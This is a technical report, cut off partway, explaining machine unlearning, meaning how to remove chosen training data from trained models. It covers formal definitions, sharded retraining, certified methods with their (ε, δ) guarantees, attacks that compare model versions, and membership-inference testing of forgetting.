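# Testing whether a model has forgotten: experiments and formal certificates in machine unlearning

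## What it means for a model to forget data

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data. Researchers have since applied the same idea to copyrighted books, mislabelled records, deliberately corrupted data and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Testing whether a removal worked requires a definition of success, and the usual one is less intuitive than the everyday word "forget" suggests.

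### How an example gets into the weights

A neural network is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and feeds the network a small batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss) and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. If the batch contains a photo of someone's cat, the photo's trace is its contribution to those adjustments. No weight is set by the photo alone, so nobody can find the photo in the network and delete it.

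Subtracting the cat photo's nudge afterwards doesn't work either. The next batch starts from weights the photo has already moved, so its nudge is slightly different from what it would have been, and so is each one after that. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this implicit dependence of later updates on earlier examples among the main reasons unlearning is hard. By the end of training, the photo has slightly altered thousands of updates, most of which had nothing to do with cats.

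*Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), splits a deletion request into two steps: removing the records from the dataset and erasing their contribution from the trained model. The second step is necessary because removing the records keeps the next model from learning from them but doesn't change the current one.

Language models sometimes retain their training text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were, when given 50 tokens from a book (a token is a word or a piece of one), to continue with the next 50 exactly. The results varied enormously by book and by model, but the largest models had memorised long stretches of some books. Anyone with a copy of those models' weights can extract the passages, even if the original text files have been deleted.

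### The model that never saw the data

The examples to be removed are the *forget set*, and the remaining training examples are the *retain set*. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Under the standard definition, an unlearned model has forgotten correctly if retraining could have produced it.

There is no single retrained model, because a training run draws random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. A number called the seed fixes those draws, and the same data with a different seed gives different weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, across five runs of a small language model with 300 million weights, differing only in their random draws, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much spread. This difference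 in performance is small, even though the models' weights differ throughout.

So finding that an unlearned model's weights differ from those of one retrained model proves nothing, since two retrained models would differ as well. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the inference fails in the other direction too: two models trained on different data can end up with the same weights. The target therefore has to be a distribution, meaning the probability with which retraining would produce each possible model. Write $D$ for the full training set, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. *Exact unlearning* then requires

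$$\mathcal{L}\big(U(A(D), S, D)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(A(D \setminus S)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution of the resulting model and $D \setminus S$ is the retain set. This has an awkward consequence for a tester who holds one model and wants to know whether it has forgotten. Strictly speaking, the definition applies to the procedure that made the model, and a single set of weights is one draw from it.

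*Approximate unlearning* takes less computation than retraining because it edits the trained model to bring it close to a retrained one. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines it generally as keeping the distance between the distributions of the edited and retrained models within some tolerance. The paper leaves the choice of distance open, so it can be measured between weights or between outputs. Closeness in weights is the stronger requirement, since two networks can give the same answer to every test question and still have different weights.

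*Certified unlearning* methods are approximate methods with a proof that their output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a model trained without the forget set. Here ε limits how far the probability of any outcome can differ between the two, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Exact unlearning is the case where both are zero. *Empirical unlearning* methods, which include most methods for neural networks, rely on experiments instead of a proof. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) note in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that the ε and δ of approximate methods are generally unknown, so they could be tiny or huge.

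### Exact unlearning by retraining less

Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but for a large model it takes a prohibitive amount of compute if requests keep arriving. The standard way to reduce that compute is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. Before any request arrives, the operator splits the training data into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each with no exchange between them, and combines their predictions by vote. A given photo sits in one shard, so only the model trained on that shard needs retraining. Within each shard, the operator adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition, so retraining can restart from the last save before the photo was added.

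Retraining with 20 shards of 50 slices each was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes. Retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the right label was among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each model had too few photos of each class. Starting every shard from a model pretrained on public data closes most of the accuracy gap, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data. The saved weights also take up storage, and sharding stops saving time once the number of requests passes roughly three times the number of shards, because by then most shards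 need retraining.

On small tasks, the trade-off can still be worthwhile. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 on Covertype, a dataset about forest cover, cut the time to retrain an affected shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026 and lowered accuracy from 71.99% to 70.60%. But *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that every extra shard is another model to train and maintain. For today's language models, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers sharding rarely practical because of the special training pipeline and storage it requires. Sharding also can't help with a model that has already been trained the ordinary way, a limitation that *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes for exact methods generally. And SISA is exact only in the sense that its result matches a sharded model retrained on the retain set, which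 may be weaker than the single large model the operator would have preferred.

### The deleted cats

Suppose the forget set is a few hundred cat photos out of several thousand. A model that has forgotten them should still label most of them correctly, because a model retrained without them would do so too. The retrained model has learned what cats look like from the remaining photos and can recognise the cats in the deleted ones as it would any other cat it had never seen.

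A network retrained without some of its training images misclassifies them about as often as other images it has never seen. *CUFG* (2025) reports error rates for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, including cats. A network retrained without a random 10% of the training images got 8.04% of those deleted images wrong, compared with 8.61% of the test images, which are never used for training. With half the training images removed, the error rates were 11.91% on the deleted images and 12.19% on the test images. These are averages over all ten classes, so the rates for cats alone will differ somewhat.

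Suppose an unlearned model gets every deleted cat photo wrong but other cat photos right. Retraining would essentially never produce such a model, so by the definition it has not forgotten correctly. It also leaks information, because anyone who notices this pattern can make a good guess at which photos somebody asked to have removed. The right error rate on the deleted photos here is around 8%, and a method can fail by producing a higher or lower one.

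Total failure on the forgotten data would be correct if the request were to remove an entire class. When the *CUFG* experiment did this, the retrained network misclassified 100% of that class because it had never seen an example with that label.

Many evaluations of language models count low overlap between a model's answer and the deleted text as success, so a model that refuses every question scores very well. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the deleted text may well give a partly correct answer based on its other training data, so the lowest score is not the best one. They also describe the opposite problem, removing too little. Suppose a company trained a model on worked mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. Blocking the model from answering those questions removes very little if the general skill it learned from them is still there. It is acceptable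 for the skill to remain only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

### An ordinary photo and a mislabelled one

Which deleted photos would the retrained model get wrong? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplies the usual measure. The *memorisation score* of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

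The first term is the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives the example its assigned label. The second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training.

If 99% of models trained with an ordinary photo of a tabby labelled "cat" get it right, against 97% of models trained without it, the photo's score is the difference, 0.02. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photo mislabelled "chair". A network with enough weights can learn even this label, so perhaps 98% of models trained with the photo would answer "chair", against perhaps 1% of models trained without it, giving a score of 0.97. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

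Measuring the scores directly would require retraining many times for each example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimated them by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and comparing, for each example, the networks trained on it with those that were not. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation was common, with about 32% of ImageNet examples scoring 0.3 or more.

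They also tried a shortcut, which failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes), froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 examples then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the entire network. Most of the memorising had happened in the frozen layers, so an operator can't remove it by retraining only the last one.

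The memorisation score indicates how much unlearning has to change the model. Zhao and colleagues observe that when an example's score is low, the original model already treats it much as a retrained one would, so leaving the model unchanged is nearly correct. For the cat labelled "chair", unlearning has to change the model's prediction. They also found that most unlearning methods did better the less memorised the forget set was, and that forget sets chosen by characteristics such as memorisation revealed failures that random ones had not.

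But a low score doesn't guarantee that a photo had no effect on the model. The score measures only whether the model gets the label right, so it can stay near zero even if training on the photo made the model noticeably more confident about it. The scores for individual photos also can't be added up to find the effect of removing a group. Removing any one ordinary cat photo changes almost nothing, but a model trained without any of them can't label a cat.

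### Data removal and concept removal

In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues drew a distinction based on this gap between a few cats and all cats. They argue that "unlearning" has come to cover two different problems. The first, which they call "untraining", is to reverse the effect of having trained on the forget set $S$. The result is compared with a model trained on $D \setminus S$, as in the definitions above. They keep the word "unlearning" for the second problem, where the forget set contains only some examples of a concept or behaviour and the goal is to remove that concept or behaviour entirely. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is the complete set of training examples that show the behaviour, the result should be indistinguishable from a model trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$.

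One illustration uses a dataset of shapes, with two circles and a star in the forget set. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because it can learn from many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set, and gets all other shapes right.

Yoon and colleagues, writing in the same year, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to use words like "suppression" or "editing" for most of the rest. To avoid confusion, this report uses *data removal* to mean undoing the effect of specific examples, and *concept removal* to mean removing a whole topic or behaviour that they represent. Similar labels already existed, but Triantafillou and colleagues object that people use them loosely, sometimes for the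 method and sometimes for the outcome. This report therefore defines each term by its reference model, which is trained without $S$ for data removal and without $S^{\text{full}}$ for concept removal.

Data removal and concept removal coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept. Otherwise they can require very different changes to the model. For example, if the forget set contains only unmemorised examples of a dangerous skill, data removal requires almost no change, while concept removal requires a large one.

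A test designed for data removal can therefore give the wrong result for knowledge removal, and vice versa. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data, so it is a sensible test to try for data removal. But if the aim is to remove knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, and the forget set is a hundred documents on the subject, the attack might find no sign that those documents were used even though the model can still explain the synthesis from other documents. The opposite error occurs when a tester quizzes a model on deleted personal photos or records and counts every correct answer as a failure, since a model retrained without them would also get some of those answers right.

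Methods designed for one kind of forgetting can also fail at another. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Shashwat Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which algorithms designed for data removal failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data.

Concept removal is also the harder of the two to define. In practice, nobody can list every training example that shows a behaviour, and people removing a concept from a large language model often don't control its training data, so their forget set may not have been in it. Some abilities have no natural $S^{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a network could learn from almost any photograph, and they exclude such abilities from their definition.

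## What a certificate guarantees, and on what conditions

A proof of forgetting needs a precisely defined reference model. Data removal has one and concept removal often doesn't, so certificates deal with data removal. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, wrote the definition that most later work uses in some form. Let $E$ be any set of possible models, such as all the models that label a particular photo "cat". An unlearning procedure earns an (ε, δ) certificate if, for every such set,

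$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in E] + \delta,$$

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. Suppose that retraining lands in $E$ 10% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning must then land in it between about 9% and 11% of the time.

The models that pass a given test form a set $E$, and the inequality has to hold for every set, so it limits every possible test of the unlearned model. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can rule out. The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published the forget set in one run out of a hundred, and otherwise retrained perfectly, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

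An unlearned model can be very close to a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which is zero unless the example was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks one of these weights from 5 to 0.0001, the result is very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows the example was there. Adding random noise of around 0.01 to every weight in both models hides this difference. Certified methods generally limit how far the unlearned model can be from the reference, then add enough noise to hide a difference of that size.

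The inequality comes from differential privacy, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out in 2006 for analysing data about people. It requires a training procedure to give nearly the same distribution of models on any two datasets that differ in one example. An operator who trains this way need not do anything when one person asks for deletion, because the model barely depended on that person. The protection weakens quickly for groups, because a guarantee of ε for one example becomes $k$ε for $k$ examples, and δ grows even faster. Certified unlearning is a weaker requirement. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new photo by finding the most similar training photo, is not differentially private, but the operator can remove a photo from it exactly by deleting the file.

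Papers use different reference models. Some compare the unlearned model with a model trained only on the retain set, as in the inequality above. Others also run the unlearning procedure on the retrained model, with an empty forget set, before comparing. In both cases the reference model usually contains noise too, so both models can be inaccurate. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, describe the extreme case: if training and unlearning both ignore the data and output random weights from the same distribution, the certificate is perfect even though the model is useless. A value of ε therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

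### What ε means for an attacker

Imagine an attacker who holds one model and knows it has one of two histories. Either the operator trained on a certain photo and then unlearned it, or the photo was never in the training data. Take δ = 0. No model is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one history as under the other, so seeing the model can shift the attacker's odds by at most that factor. If the two histories were equally likely at the start, the odds end up at $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1 at most, and the attacker's best possible accuracy is

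$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Real attackers seldom start from even odds. If only one user in a hundred has asked for deletion, an attacker starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a given user did, and the same factor applies to those odds.

| ε | Best accuracy from even odds | Highest certainty starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
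| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A positive δ raises the ceiling for even odds to $(e^{\varepsilon}+\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which makes no practical difference when δ is 0.00001.

At ε = 5, a certificate guarantees almost nothing, because it allows for an attack that is right 993 times in 1,000. Such an attack may not exist, since ε is an upper limit from a proof, and proofs can be loose. Guo and colleagues found a large gap between the error their method allowed for and the error it made. An operator with such a certificate learns little from it and has to rely on experiments.

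Guessing which of two people asked for deletion can be easier than guessing whether one person's data was ever in the training set. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that two unlearned models with the same retain set but different forget sets are each within ε of the same reference, and so within 2ε of each other. At ε = 1, this raises the maximum accuracy of a guess from 73.1% to 88.1%.

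### A Newton step for linear models

Guo and colleagues proposed a method for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. With a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, the training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Removing an example changes the loss slightly and moves that point. The method has four steps.

1. Draw a random vector $b$ and add $b^{\top}w$ to the training loss, where $w$ is the list of weights. This tilts the bowl in a random direction, and it is the only place where noise enters.
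2. Train until the weights reach the lowest point, $w^{*}$.
3. When a deletion request arrives, jump to $w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1}\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the remaining loss curves around $w^{*}$.
4. Compute an upper bound on the error of the jump and add it to a running total. Once the total exceeds a budget of $\sigma\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\log(1.5/\delta)}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the random tilt, retrain from scratch.

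The jump is a Newton step, which assumes the bowl is exactly quadratic. That is true in least-squares regression, so the jump lands on the retrained solution and ε is zero without any noise. In logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, the jump lands slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal the removed example. The random tilt hides this because a model with a small error looks just like one at the lowest point of a bowl with a slightly different tilt.

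The largest test used a million photos from LSUN, a collection of scenes in ten classes, with a fixed network turning each photo into features. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. This loss occurs at the outset, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

The certificate covers only the linear layer, but Feldman and Zhang found that most memorising can happen in the earlier layers. It therefore protects the whole model only if those layers never saw the data to be deleted. In the LSUN test, they were trained on public photos. When no public data is available, Guo and colleagues train the earlier layers with differential privacy instead. On photos of house numbers at ε ≈ 0.1, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

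The proof also assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss, which in practice it often doesn't. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) worked out the effect of stopping training early in ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). After 1,000 steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is so high that the certificate gives practically no protection against an attacker. It became competitive with other methods only after 5,000 steps or more.

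One Newton step is less accurate in logistic regression with as many weights as examples, but a second step can help. For this setting, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that the distance to the retrained solution scales as $p^{-1/2}$ after one step and $p^{-3/2}$ after two, where $p$ is the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, the second step makes the distance 10,000 times smaller, so less noise is needed to hide it.

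### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

A neural network's loss has many local minima rather than one, so there is no obvious point to move the parameters to. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming nothing about the shape of the loss or how the operator trained the original model.

Their main method starts by clipping the trained model: if the list of weights, treated as a vector, is longer than a limit $C_0$, they shrink it to that length. Any two clipped models are then at most $2C_0$ apart, including the trained model and its retrained counterpart. Next come $T$ steps of training on the retain set alone. At each step, they clip the gradient to a length of at most $C_1$, update the weights and add Gaussian noise to every weight. The forget set plays no part in these steps, so its only remaining trace is in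 the starting point, and the noise gradually buries that. In the simplest version, the noise needs a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\gamma T\big)^2,$$

where γ is the learning rate. Halving ε quadruples the variance. Taking more steps reduces the noise per step at first, but past $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$ it increases it again, because the clipped gradients can push two models apart. Once the certificate holds, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set repairs the accuracy, and this can't weaken the certificate because it doesn't touch the forget set. A variant clips the whole model at each step instead of the gradient.

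The CIFAR-10 tests used a network with 20,000 weights, a random 10% of the photos as the forget set, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Accuracy fell to almost nothing in the noisy phase but recovered quickly. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. The saving was larger at a target of 40%, which took 10 epochs compared with 18. Koloskova and colleagues concede that full retraining may still be the best choice for someone with enough computing power.

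They also tried a larger network, with all but the last few layers pretrained on public data and then fixed. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, only two fewer than retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

Larger networks are a problem because noise of standard deviation σ on each of $d$ weights adds up to a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while the clipped gradient stays the same length. Going from 20,000 weights to 2 billion would make this vector about 316 times longer. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the method on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

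Dolgova and Stich also raise a more basic objection. The proof holds for any two starting models within the length limit, including a network with random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns a trained network into a good unlearned one in far fewer steps than retraining takes. The guarantee then implies that the same fine-tuning will turn a random network into a good one in the same number of steps, with a failure probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high, plus $2\delta$. That would be a faster way to retrain, so under this kind of worst-case proof, unlearning can't both keep accuracy high and be faster than the fastest possible retraining.

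At ε = 1, if unlearning misses its accuracy target 5% of the time when starting from the trained network, it can miss it at most about 14% of the time when starting from a random one. Most of the savings on CIFAR-10 should therefore be available without the old model, and would come from a better training recipe than the one used for the retraining baseline. Running the whole procedure from random weights would be a simple way to check this.

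### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan's method uses a copy of the weights from partway through training, which many operators already have. The operator trains the model for $T$ steps of gradient descent, saves the weights at step $T-K$, and adds Gaussian noise to the final weights before anyone uses the model. When a deletion request arrives, the operator goes back to the saved copy, trains for $K$ steps on the retain set, and adds fresh noise to the result. If nobody saved a copy, the operator can reconstruct one by undoing the training steps mathematically.

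The proof compares this path with the one retraining would have taken from the same starting weights. Until the checkpoint, the paths differ only because $m$ of the $n$ training examples contributed to one and not the other. A limit $G$ on the size of each gradient and a limit $L$ on how fast gradients change (the smoothness constant) together cap the distance between them. The noise must then have standard deviation

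$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{L\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

where $h(K)$ falls to zero as the rewind approaches the start of training. At $K = T$ the method is ordinary retraining and needs no noise. In between, unfortunately, $h(K)$ falls slowly, whereas for convex losses the noise can shrink exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Koloskova and colleagues object that the required noise grows exponentially with the smoothness constant, which can make it prohibitive.

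These conditions rule out much of standard practice. The theorem requires gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, with a constant step size. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan used large batches instead, replaced the network's usual activation functions with smooth ones, and estimated $G$ and $L$ by sampling. They acknowledge that this makes the level of certification imprecise, although an audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues did not falsify the guarantee.

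In a test on classifying celebrity photos by gender, removing two of the 100 celebrities took 0.91 hours with a 19% rewind and 2.06 hours with a 44% rewind, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. After unlearning, the AUC was around 0.95, compared with 0.984 for exact retraining. On hospital records, where the model predicted whether a patient would stay longer than a week, the AUC barely changed from 0.73.

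Those results look good, but they come from a fixed noise level of 0.01 rather than one chosen to meet a target ε. In an appendix, Mu and Klabjan report that their method and the other certified methods they tested performed reasonably only at very high values of ε. Such values are still useful for comparing methods, but the guarantee they give is too weak to protect anyone.

### Less noise for the same certificate

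Much of the noise in these methods protects against cases that never arise. Three papers from 2026 each try to remove some of this noise by dropping a different worst-case assumption.

Benarroch and colleagues fit the noise to the example being deleted. A typical cat photo influences a model much less than one labelled "chair", so hiding its removal should take less noise. At each training step $k$, they measure how far example $i$ moves the weights,

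$$\Delta_{i,k} = \eta\,\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_k; x_i, y_i)\rVert,$$

where η is the step size and $\theta_k$ the current weights. They add up these movements, discounting early ones where later training pulls the two paths back together, and set the noise from the total. In a test on estimating depth from indoor photos, this needed a median of 11 times less noise than a single level safe for every example. For 98.9% of examples, it needed at most half as much.

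The model in that test was a linear layer with 1,537 weights on top of a fixed network. The proof covers smooth convex losses if training is deterministic, but only ridge regression if training is noisy. It also applies to only one deletion request at a time. The noise level reveals something about the deleted example, since more noise suggests that the example was unusual. Benarroch and colleagues calculate this privacy loss separately.

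Differential privacy has to hide the entire dataset, while unlearning only has to hide the deleted data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use this difference to set the noise according to the retained data. Suppose an employer publishes the median of salaries that could lie anywhere between zero and a million pounds. In the worst case, with half the salaries at each extreme, one person can shift the median by hundreds of thousands of pounds. But if the retained salaries near the middle are a few hundred pounds apart, no deleted salary can have shifted the median by more than that, so the noise only has to hide a shift of that size.

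The same idea applied to a Newton step reduces the noise by the cube of a ratio, so a loss that curves ten times more sharply than the worst case needs a thousandth of the noise. On handwritten digits, with each image compressed to 50 numbers or fewer, this brought accuracy close to that of retraining in settings where worst-case noise left it near chance. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the required noise level efficiently, and a method that needs a full retraining to find it would save no computation.

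Dolgova and Stich return to noisy fine-tuning of neural networks. They divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, with the others frozen. The variance per weight is the same, but with 100 equal blocks each step's noise vector is a tenth as long, and training has a chance to recover between steps. They also replace the length limit $C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained and retrained models. They report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 no longer collapses. With the second change, however, the certificate holds only if the estimate is right, and the estimate is an experimental result.

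### A bound on a single score

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, offer something more modest than an (ε, δ) certificate. Their method, SALA, scores each example by the log-odds that the model assigns to the correct label. This score has one distribution over many runs of retraining and another over many runs of unlearning. The gap between them is one minus the area where the two curves overlap, so it is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

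SALA first estimates a target distribution for each example, using models that did or did not train on it. It then adds a term to an existing unlearning method to pull each score towards its target, and stops when, for example, 95% of examples lie within two standard deviations of their targets. With those settings and some simplifying assumptions, the proof bounds the gap at about 0.10. With a gap of 0.10, an attacker who starts from even odds and sees only this score for a deleted example can guess correctly at most 55% of the time, about the same limit as ε = 0.2 gives.

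Xiao and colleagues describe the measured gap of about 0.11 as matching the bound, but it is slightly above it, which a true upper bound doesn't allow. One of the assumptions probably doesn't hold, such as exact knowledge of the target distributions. The theorem also requires each example to land near its target in 95% of runs, while the stopping rule checks that 95% of examples do so in one run. A few examples could therefore miss their targets in every run and the rule would still be satisfied. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who look at something else, such as the model's weights or its answers about similar photos.

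### An attacker with both models

Suppose ten employees earn an average of £50,000. One asks for their salary to be removed from the data, and the employer recalculates the average from the other nine, which gives £49,000. This is exact unlearning, with ε and δ both zero. But anyone who wrote down the old average can work out that that employee earns 10 × £50,000 − 9 × £49,000 = £59,000.

The same subtraction works on trained models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks by Min Chen and colleagues in 2021 and Martin Bertran and colleagues in 2024 that use the difference between the original and unlearned models to identify or reconstruct deleted examples. In 2025, Wang and colleagues built an audit that trains a network to reconstruct data from that difference.

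The Newton step shows why simple models are so vulnerable. An attacker who subtracts the old weights from the new ones gets exactly $H^{-1}\Delta$. The matrix $H$ depends on the retained data, but someone with similar data can estimate it. Multiplying the difference by $H$ gives $\Delta$, which for a linear model is a known multiple of the old weights plus a scalar multiple of the deleted example's features. The method's noise doesn't prevent this attack because it is added only once, during the original training. Both models therefore contain the same random term, which cancels in the subtraction.

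Mu and Klabjan tested a two-model attack, adapted from the one by Chen and colleagues, on their celebrity photos. The attacker tried to distinguish photos of the deleted celebrities from photos of people who were never in the training data. An attack given only an exactly retrained model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, while one also given the original model reached 0.81. Their rewinding method, with noise added to both models, lowered this to between 0.68 and 0.77. On the hospital records, where the models were less accurate, attacks with and without the original model both stayed near chance.

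They caution that attacks like this can detect differences between the two groups of people rather than traces of training, and that this may explain the high score for exact retraining. However, the attack on the retrained model alone found no such difference between the same groups, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

None of this contradicts the certificate. The definition compares two distributions of a single model, the unlearned one and the reference, so its limit on accuracy applies to an attacker who has only that model. It doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from having both the original and unlearned models. A better unlearning procedure alone couldn't provide that limit, because the original model contains information about the deleted photo, and no change to the new model can remove it. This matters in practice whenever people can keep copies of a model's weights,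 or records of its answers, from before the deletion.

Differential privacy protects against attacks that subtract one version of a model from another. As Heinzler and colleagues note, a model trained with it can already satisfy the unlearning guarantee, so the operator never has to release a second version to compare with the first. However, training this way reduces accuracy, which certified unlearning was supposed to avoid.

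Heinzler and colleagues stress that a certificate for deleted records need not protect the people whose data stays in the model. For example, if an average covers only two salaries and one person withdraws, exact retraining reveals the other person's salary.

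## Testing forgetting with membership inference

Most unlearning methods for neural networks come without a certificate, so users have to test whether the method worked. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which researchers first used to study privacy leaks. An attacker can often tell whether a photo was in the training data because networks tend to make more confident predictions about photos they were trained on.

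### A guessing game

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the unlearning.

1. The challenger trains a model, picks a forget set from the training data and unlearns it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they draw an example from the forget set. On tails, they draw one that was never in the training data.
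3. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses which way the coin fell. The attacker also knows how the training and unlearning work and can collect more data from the same source.

In a retrained model, a forgotten photo has had no more influence than a never-seen one. If both photos come from the same source, even the best possible attacker will be right only half the time. A convenient measure of success is the attacker's *advantage*, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so a coin toss has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. (A certificate caps the advantage of every possible attacker, which is why a successful attack can also put a lower limit on ε.)

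The attacker in this game never sees the original model, so the game doesn't cover attacks that subtract one version of a model from another. But the attacker does know exactly how the model was trained, which is unrealistic because few outsiders would. Hayes and colleagues accept this unrealistic strength because papers on unlearning rarely specify which attacker they are defending against, and resisting a weak attacker is little evidence that a method would resist a strong one.

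### Why ordinary attacks need adapting

An ordinary membership inference attack distinguishes photos the model was trained on from photos it wasn't. A forgotten photo doesn't fit either group, because the model was trained on it and then altered to forget it.

To see how much difference this makes, it helps to have a score for each photo. If a model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the score is the log-odds

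$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 when $p$ is 50%, about 1 when it is 73% and about 3 when it is 95%. Networks give many photos probabilities very close to 100%, and the log-odds spread these out so that small differences in confidence become visible.

Suppose a photo scores around 8 in models trained on it, around 3 in models that have unlearned it and around 1 in models that never had it, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary attack compares only the trained models with those that never had the photo, so it puts the dividing line halfway between 8 and 1, at 4.5. It then classifies 93% of the unlearned models as never having had the photo, and a tester would probably conclude that the unlearning method works well. But an attacker who has learned where unlearned models score would put the line at 2, and would correctly distinguish them from models that never had the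 photo 84% of the time.

### Population attacks

The simplest way to adapt the attack is to collect scores from many forgotten and never-seen examples and learn one rule that separates the two groups. Hayes and colleagues call this a *population attack* because the same rule applies to every example.

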